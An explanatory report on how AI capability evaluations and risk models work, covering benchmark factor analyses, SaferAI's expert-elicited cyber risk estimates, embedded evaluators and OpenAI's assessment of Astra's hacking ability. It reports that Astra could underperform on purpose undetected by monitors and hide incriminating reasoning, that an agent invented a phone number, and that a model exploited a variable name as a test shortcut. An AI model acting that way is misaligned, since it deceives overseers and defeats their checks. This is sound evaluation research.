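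At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. He and colleagues link the later growth to accumulated experience but can't separate this from the effect of better models. Demirer and colleagues give more weight to the models, because the gains of early Claude Code users levelled off and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Learning alone would probably have produced a smoother rise. However, when He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so a jump near a release is not strong evidence that the new model caused it.

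Whatever the cause, output at the company rose steeply in early 2026, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February audit. Someone who followed only that benchmark would have expected large gains too early, in the spring of 2025, and would then have seen progress slow just as developers' output began to climb.

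## Attempts to turn scores into predictions of impact

Forecasting developers' output from SWE-bench scores requires a rule for converting points into finished work. Researchers have been building parts of such rules. Some estimate the abilities behind many scores, and others design tests around paid work. SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, asks experts to translate scores into an attacker's chance of success. Researchers have checked most of this work only against other benchmarks or other people's estimates, not against real-world events.

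### Separating abilities from scores

A capability index reduces ability to one number. A latent factor model, which psychologists use to analyse questionnaires and intelligence tests, allows for several abilities. It assumes that

x = Lf + e.

Here x is a model's list of benchmark scores, and f is its list of unobserved abilities, called factors. L is a table of loadings, which set how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is error specific to each benchmark, for example from a confusing answer format. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between scores. If two mathematics tests load heavily on one factor and a history quiz does not, that factor is probably more specific than general skill at tests.

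In practice, nearly all benchmark scores rise together, so these analyses tend to find one dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that this factor is mostly a stand-in for the size of the model. Size is the starting point of a scaling-law model, which predicts a benchmark score directly from the computation used in training:

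score = σ(α + β log c), where c is the amount of computation.

A later version by Ruan and colleagues replaces c with a few weighted sums of the model's scores on other benchmarks. Kearns objects that this method treats all variation in scores as variation in ability, so the quirks of individual benchmarks end up in the ability estimates.

His structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

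B′ = L[w log n] + E.

B′ holds the transformed scores of all the models, n is each model's number of parameters (the adjustable values set in training), and w determines how fast each ability grows with size. E is the error. Two models of equal size can still differ in ability, because the estimated abilities include a residual. The transformation allows for lucky guesses and for scores that follow an S-shaped curve:

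expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β))).

In this formula, c is the chance of guessing correctly, θ is ability, β is difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. On questions with five options, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 60%, because guessing alone gives 20% and the model gains half of the remaining 80 percentage points.

Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The questions range from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, while the three largest factors in the structured model accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

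The S-shaped transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, although Kearns concludes that including size exposed it as an illusion. When he used the transformation without including size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. Adding size improved the two measures of fit that favor simpler models but made the others slightly worse.

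### How well the structured model predicts unseen tests

To test prediction, Kearns withheld one of the 19 question sets at a time and estimated models' abilities from the other 18. He learned how scores on the withheld set depended on those abilities from the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This resembles forecasting a new frontier model's performance from that of weaker models.

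The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156 on the transformed scale, compared with 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for size alone. It beat their method on 12 of the 19 sets, but about 70% of the difference in average error came from one set, which tested working out when events happened. Kearns found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). He treated the two lists of errors as unrelated samples, although both methods predicted the same 19 sets. A paired test on his published errors gives p ≈ 0.18, so the advantage could still easily be due to chance.

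The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Many of the 4,395 models are closely related, and an earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones. All 4,395 are open models from before March 2025, when the leaderboard's organisers closed it because they judged its tests obsolete.

The outcome to be predicted in this test was performance on another part of the same benchmark. Kearns acknowledges that the questions are contrived and that none are about safety. His results are evidence about whether abilities estimated from some puzzles carry over to other puzzles, but they don't show whether those abilities predict anything a user or an attacker does.

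### Benchmarks built from paid work

A more direct approach is to make the test resemble a job. In OpenAI's GDPval, models create the kinds of documents and other files that professionals are paid to make, and experienced professionals compare these with a human's work without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept what the AI delivers. This judgment is closer to an economic outcome than an exam score is, but no actual client has to pay for the work or rely on it.

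A GDPval result can also appear as an Elo rating, a measure from chess based on how often competitors beat each other. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The rating measures only relative quality, so a 100-point lead doesn't show whether either model's reports are good enough to send to a client.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether economic benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks that met minimum coverage requirements. The main tests used only the 96 configurations, from 89 distinct models, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

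Four of the benchmarks counted as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and two tests of agents that handle conversations and use tools. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, searching long texts and following instructions.

### Why Zhu's two tests disagree

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu adjusted every score for release date instead of size, then ran a factor analysis on the remaining variation. Zhu counted a factor only if it explained more variation than factors from random data of the same shape usually do. Only one factor did, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

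Before the adjustment for date, the largest factor explained as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks. The next explained 0.91, less than the roughly 1.57 it needed to count. That threshold is hard to reach with 96 configurations. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but the loadings were imprecise.

In the predictive test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in the withheld scores, while three factors estimated from the same eleven explained 80.8%. The gain is small but statistically clear, and it appeared for three of the four economic benchmarks. It also depends on the prediction method, because the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, though those methods were less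 accurate overall.

The two tests measure different things, and they can also disagree because a second ability can improve predictions slightly even when it is too weak to distinguish from noise as a separate factor. The predictive test shows that the other benchmarks contain more useful information than their average does. That extra information isn't specifically economic, because the same method improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more.

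Neither test shows that an economic benchmark adds information beyond general ability. The other three economic benchmarks were always among the predictors, and Zhu notes that a stronger test would withhold all four at once. About a fifth of the variation in economic scores was unexplained and could reflect either a distinct skill at paid work or just noise.

In both tests, the outcome was another benchmark. To find out whether GDPval helps predict events in the world, researchers would need to measure its incremental validity, which is how much a prediction improves when they add GDPval to the information they already have. Suppose a freelance platform recorded how often clients accepted work from each of 60 models, and general ability explained 60% of the differences in acceptance. GDPval would be nearly redundant for this purpose if adding it raised that figure to 62%, but worth its cost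 if adding it raised the figure to 75%.

Such a study would have to compare models released at about the same time. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. Company revenue, user numbers and reported attacks have also grown over the same period, so benchmark scores will correlate with all three even if the scores measure nothing relevant to them.

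### From a benchmark task to an attacker's chance of success

SaferAI's approach aims to estimate harm itself. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), examined one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. Cybersecurity experts then considered five Cybench challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each challenge, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

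The experts raised the 25% to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and gave 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest challenges. Only five experts contributed to the later estimates, in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth challenge, the three members of one group ended at 55% to 60%, while both members of the other gave 33%.

Experts disagreed about what a given Cybench result implies. Some thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that could solve Cybench problems. Others thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few people know how to use a model well. Better measurements of Cybench performance could not settle this disagreement.

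Discussion probably made each group look more certain than its members had been. One expert in the first group started at 40% on the fourth challenge and moved to 55% after hearing from colleagues who had started at 55% and 60%. The experts also saw the challenges in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time.

Now that Mythos Preview has saturated Cybench, a mapping based on it would give any stronger model about the same estimate.

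### From one step to a full risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a whole attack. It uses the four factors of the opening section's harm formula, but calculates one of them, the chance of success, from the steps of the attack. Every step must work, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before it. Small improvements at each step therefore produce a larger proportional improvement overall. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, 7.8% of attempts succeed. Raising each step to 65% brings this to 11.6%, an increase of about half.

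Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. For quantities without a natural limit, such as the number of attackers, the average comes from

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

The high end of a range can matter more than the best guess. In a hypothetical case where damage is most likely $2 million but could be anything from $1 million to $15 million, the average is $4 million.

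*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI invited 43 experts and nine took part. Just one kind of attack required about 50 estimates from each expert, so SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates for the rest by playing five invented cybersecurity experts. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

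For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, SaferAI collected estimates from both the human and the simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After the computer combined each group's estimates, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' figure.

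Some results also seem to come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. In two of the nine cases, AI available in late 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts argued that the tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges with AI than without it. In the invented case above, narrowing the range to between $1 million and $3 million would halve the average to $2 million without changing the most likely value.

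The largest estimated increase in risk from current AI was in amateur phishing. SaferAI based all its estimates on Cybench and another hacking benchmark, BountyBench, neither of which tests how well a model deceives people. That result therefore depends mostly on what the simulated experts already assumed about AI and phishing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents its results as illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

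### How far the answer moves

An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive such a model is to the success rate. If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new AI model raises the success rate to 3%, expected damage rises to $30 million.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The two rows on experts' views are based on the disagreement over the fourth challenge in SaferAI's pilot, and they assume that AI helps only with the malware step. The cautious group's 33% is 1.32 times the 25% baseline, and the other group's average of 58% is 2.33 times.

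| Assumption | Attackers | Success rate | Expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 100 | 2% | $20 million |
| New model | 100 | 3% | $30 million |
| New model, cautious experts | 100 | 2.6% | $26 million |
| New model, worried experts | 100 | 4.7% | $47 million |
| New model attracts more attackers | 200 | 3% | $60 million |
| New model, but arrests halve the number of attackers | 50 | 3% | $15 million |

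The extra damage is about $6 million if the cautious experts are right and about $27 million if the worried ones are. Doubling the number of attackers changes the result even more, and a hacking benchmark provides almost no evidence about that number. A higher success rate can also increase the number of attackers by making crime more attractive, but Murray and colleagues leave this link out for simplicity.

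They also warn that their method probably underestimates rare disasters. At a 3% success rate, there are about 30 successful attacks a year, which do about $30 million of damage at $1 million each. If one success in 1,000 does $1 billion of damage instead, expected damage doubles to about $60 million a year. But in 97% of years no $1 billion attack happens, so the recorded damage is still about $30 million.

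### Checking a risk model against events

SaferAI has tested parts of its process. In one experiment, its researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer would catch some large errors, but the remaining estimates could still be inaccurate. Comparing simulated experts with human ones does not show that the estimates are accurate either, because nobody knows whether the human experts were right.

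Murray and colleagues say that there is too little data on harm from AI to validate such models properly. They argue that numbers still have an advantage over words like "significant" because they can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, the model needs correcting. This test is harder to apply to risks with no record to compare against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives loss of control over an AI system as an example, and adds that other harms, such as discrimination, are difficult to express as clear estimates.

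Records of cybercrime do exist, but total damage alone is a poor check on predictions. In the example, arrests cut the damage to $15 million even though the new model made each attempt more likely to succeed. Researchers would need to count attempts and successes separately, and to publish their predictions before the counts were known.

Smaller predicted changes would be hard to confirm even with perfect records. A rise from 2% to 3% means 30 successful attacks a year instead of 20. If attacks are independent, chance alone makes the difference between two years vary by about seven attacks, so a gap of ten would not be convincing. Records from the four years before and after the model's release would probably be enough, but by then attackers would be using newer models.

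## What deeper access adds to a score, and how reliable expert judgement is

Companies decide within weeks whether to release a model, long before anyone can compare a prediction of harm with what happened. They rely partly on people with access beyond the public product, who sometimes say they know more about a model's potential harm than its scores show. This deeper access reveals a lot about what a model can do and how it behaves, but less about attackers and the defences they will meet, which also affect how much harm occurs.

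### What each kind of access can reveal

Casper and colleagues argued early for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access to its weights and internal activity, the auditor can attack the model more effectively, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and study how it reaches an answer. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training methods, data and internal test results, so they could examine how the developer built the model and target their tests better.

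Testing a version without safeguards helps separate what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 60 questions about hands-on biological knowledge, on which the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct would raise its score to 90%. A tester with only the public model can't tell where between those two figures its ability lies. But removing refusals doesn't always raise a score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and a version without refusals scored 0.35.

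Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while it works, can show that a model took a shortcut. In another protein test, the model had to find which of five candidates bind to a target, without being told that only one does. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions had inferred that there was only one from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test. But traces are becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

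Logs and internal documents can explain events that scores don't capture, as the agents' messages did for the Hugging Face attack. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers, and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this material, so readers can see which ones they can't check for themselves.

Long use on real work shows how much a model's value depends on the way people use it. According to Zvi's summary of staff impressions in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, employees could give the model an engineering goal and leave it to work, which they couldn't do with Opus. It was slow, so they gained little from it when they watched it closely, and it often confused correlation with causation. These impressions come from the company that sells the model, and METR's first trial with developers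 showed that people can be wrong about whether a tool makes them faster.

Companies also see how people misuse their products. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* mentions a September report in which Anthropic described people using Claude for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Such records are more direct evidence about harm than anything else on this list, but they cover only the misuse a company detects, and they can't exist for a model nobody has used yet.

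### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as model evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for a developer's safety claims. Outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is strong in that case because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

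Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same".

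Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A team that small can still find problems, but finding none is weak reassurance. Suppose three internal documents describe a serious fault and the team has time to read a tenth of all documents. If it picks them at random, it will miss all three 73% of the time. It should do much better if its members know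 where to look or if staff tell them.

This makes it important that staff feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

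On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them credible partners but said that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. (Mowshowitz is the blogger Zvi.)

Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are a separate problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profit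 evaluators can avoid this conflict if they have enough independent funding. One of them, METR, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

All these arrangements are voluntary, so the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that legislation include embedded evaluators.

### Open-world evaluations

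Researchers outside the companies can also learn more by watching a public model closely on a real task than they would from a score. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose doing this regularly. An open-world evaluation uses one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a puzzle that blocks automated visitors to a website.

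In their first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

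The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. A test that recorded only whether Apple accepted the app would have missed this, as well as the fact that the app's sound switch did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number.

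One success in one attempt is weak evidence about reliability, because at the 95% confidence level it rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank models and are hard to reproduce, and recommend that researchers publish their logs and costs. They see the result mainly as an early warning that spammers could soon submit apps in bulk, and they told Apple four weeks before they told the public. The experiment shows that this is becoming feasible and cheap, but not how many people will try it.

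Close observation doesn't always settle what a result means. In an earlier case, Claude agents spent about $20,000 writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, but once it had grown to around 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something else. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a program well below professional standards. More logs would not have resolved their disagreement about which comparison mattered.

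### How OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. A benchmark of known flaws can't show whether a model can do either. OpenAI had also retired two of the tests it used for the level below, because models had saturated them.

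On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench contributed less to this conclusion than it might seem. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead took control of the program using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a private version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

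The evidence closest to the definition came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating-system kernel, and common research tools. They supervised it but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra, using up to 64 subagents, had a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to develop an attack that gave an ordinary user full control.

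These results show that Astra can sometimes exploit well-defended systems without guidance. OpenAI describes only two such targets, so whether Astra can do this in "many" systems is a matter of judgement. The outside company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results could be right if Irregular's targets had stronger defences or its runs had smaller budgets. Treating Astra as Critical was a reasonable precaution, because wrongly deciding that it was not Critical could have done far more damage than the opposite mistake.

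### Whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research

In its recent system cards, Anthropic has to decide whether AI has doubled the pace of its own research. The card for Mythos Preview says the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". Anthropic's capability index could still measure progress, and it had begun rising much faster. If AI had caused that acceleration, it might well have crossed the doubling threshold.

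Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and attributed the gains to human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive.

The interviewees were well placed to know who had the main idea, but they may have been worse at judging how much AI had sped up the routine work around it. The evidence is also retrospective, so any acceleration from researchers using Mythos Preview itself would not have appeared yet.

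OpenAI used tests to answer the equivalent question for Astra. In one, the model had to find the causes of 41 real bugs that had come up in OpenAI's research and taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78%, below the level that would indicate High capability in AI self-improvement. A debugging test can't measure whether research as a whole has sped up, but it is easier to repeat on the next model than interviews about a particular discovery.

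Outsiders could check little of the evidence behind the two companies' decisions:

| Evidence | Result | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Astra on ExploitBench | 100% | The benchmark is public, but the result needs a less restricted version of Astra |
| Astra on 20 recent flaws | far ahead of Sol | nothing, because the test is private |
| Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system | working attacks on both | nothing until OpenAI names the products |
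| Irregular's tests of Astra | 86 of 226 challenges solved | a second opinion, from a company working with OpenAI |
| Anthropic's capability index | trend 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep | the method, but not the scores on internal benchmarks |
| Anthropic's interviews | gains due to human research | nothing, though external reviewers received more detail |

OpenAI withheld the product names to protect users of unpatched software. It reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, so they could eventually confirm them.

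### Whether release documents are advertising

Some critics say that readers should treat everything a company publishes about a new model as advertising. Companies spend billions of dollars before each release and need it to attract customers and investors, so they have reason to pick flattering tests and striking examples. When Amodei wrote his September essay, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can take even a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful.

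The companies' defenders reply that warning customers about a catastrophe is an odd way to sell business software. They also point out that the companies admit mistakes in the same documents that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Zvi thinks the leading companies play down risks more often than they exaggerate them, with some exceptions, especially in recruitment. He argues that Anthropic would have attracted far more attention by releasing Mythos Preview than by withholding it.

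OpenAI's system card for Astra partly supports the defenders, because it reports the suspected contamination and says that Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. An advertisement would probably have left both out. But a system card can describe each test accurately and still mislead readers through its choice of tests.

Companies also have a commercial interest in reassuring conclusions. The Critical designation is more believable because it went against that interest. It required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built them. Anthropic's conclusion about its research pace was more convenient for the company and rested on evidence that the public could not see. An outside check is therefore more valuable for that conclusion, though this doesn't mean the conclusion is wrong.

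### Experts' record as forecasters

Expert panels have made large errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters overestimated how much models would help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit much of the other evidence, in which scores rose quickly and practical effects were smaller than the scores suggested.

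These forecasters mostly lacked inside access to the models. People with that access have also made predictions, but these are often hard to score. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If no such takeover happened in 2027, that would not refute his claim, because it is about what agents could do.

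### How much an expert report should change a reader's mind

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 10% probability that a new model is a step change in dangerous ability. New evidence changes the odds by this rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is with a step change than without one. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the model's benchmark score is twice as likely under a step change, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. An expert then reports alarming results from her own independent tests. If such a report is eight times as likely under a step change, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%.

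The second update is this large only if her report adds new evidence. An expert who runs her own tests might raise the alarm 80% of the time if there is a step change and 10% of the time if there isn't, which gives the ratio of eight. An expert who is only reacting to the same high score might raise the alarm 80% of the time in either case. The ratio would then be one, and the reader should stay at 18%. If the reader thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of expert, the false-alarm rate is 45%, the ratio is about 1.8, and the probability rises to only 28%.

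The same reasoning applies when several experts agree. A second independent alarm would raise the reader's estimate from 64% to 93%, but a second expert who had only read the first expert's report would add nothing.

Reports are also weaker evidence when the developer chooses which ones to publicise. If five testers work independently and there is no step change, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 41%. When the developer quotes only the most alarmed of the five, the reader should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a step change from 18% to about 35%, not to the 64% that an alarm from a single independent tester would justify. Similarly, the calmest of five reports should lower the estimate only to 13%, whereas one calm report from a single independent tester would lower it to about 5%.
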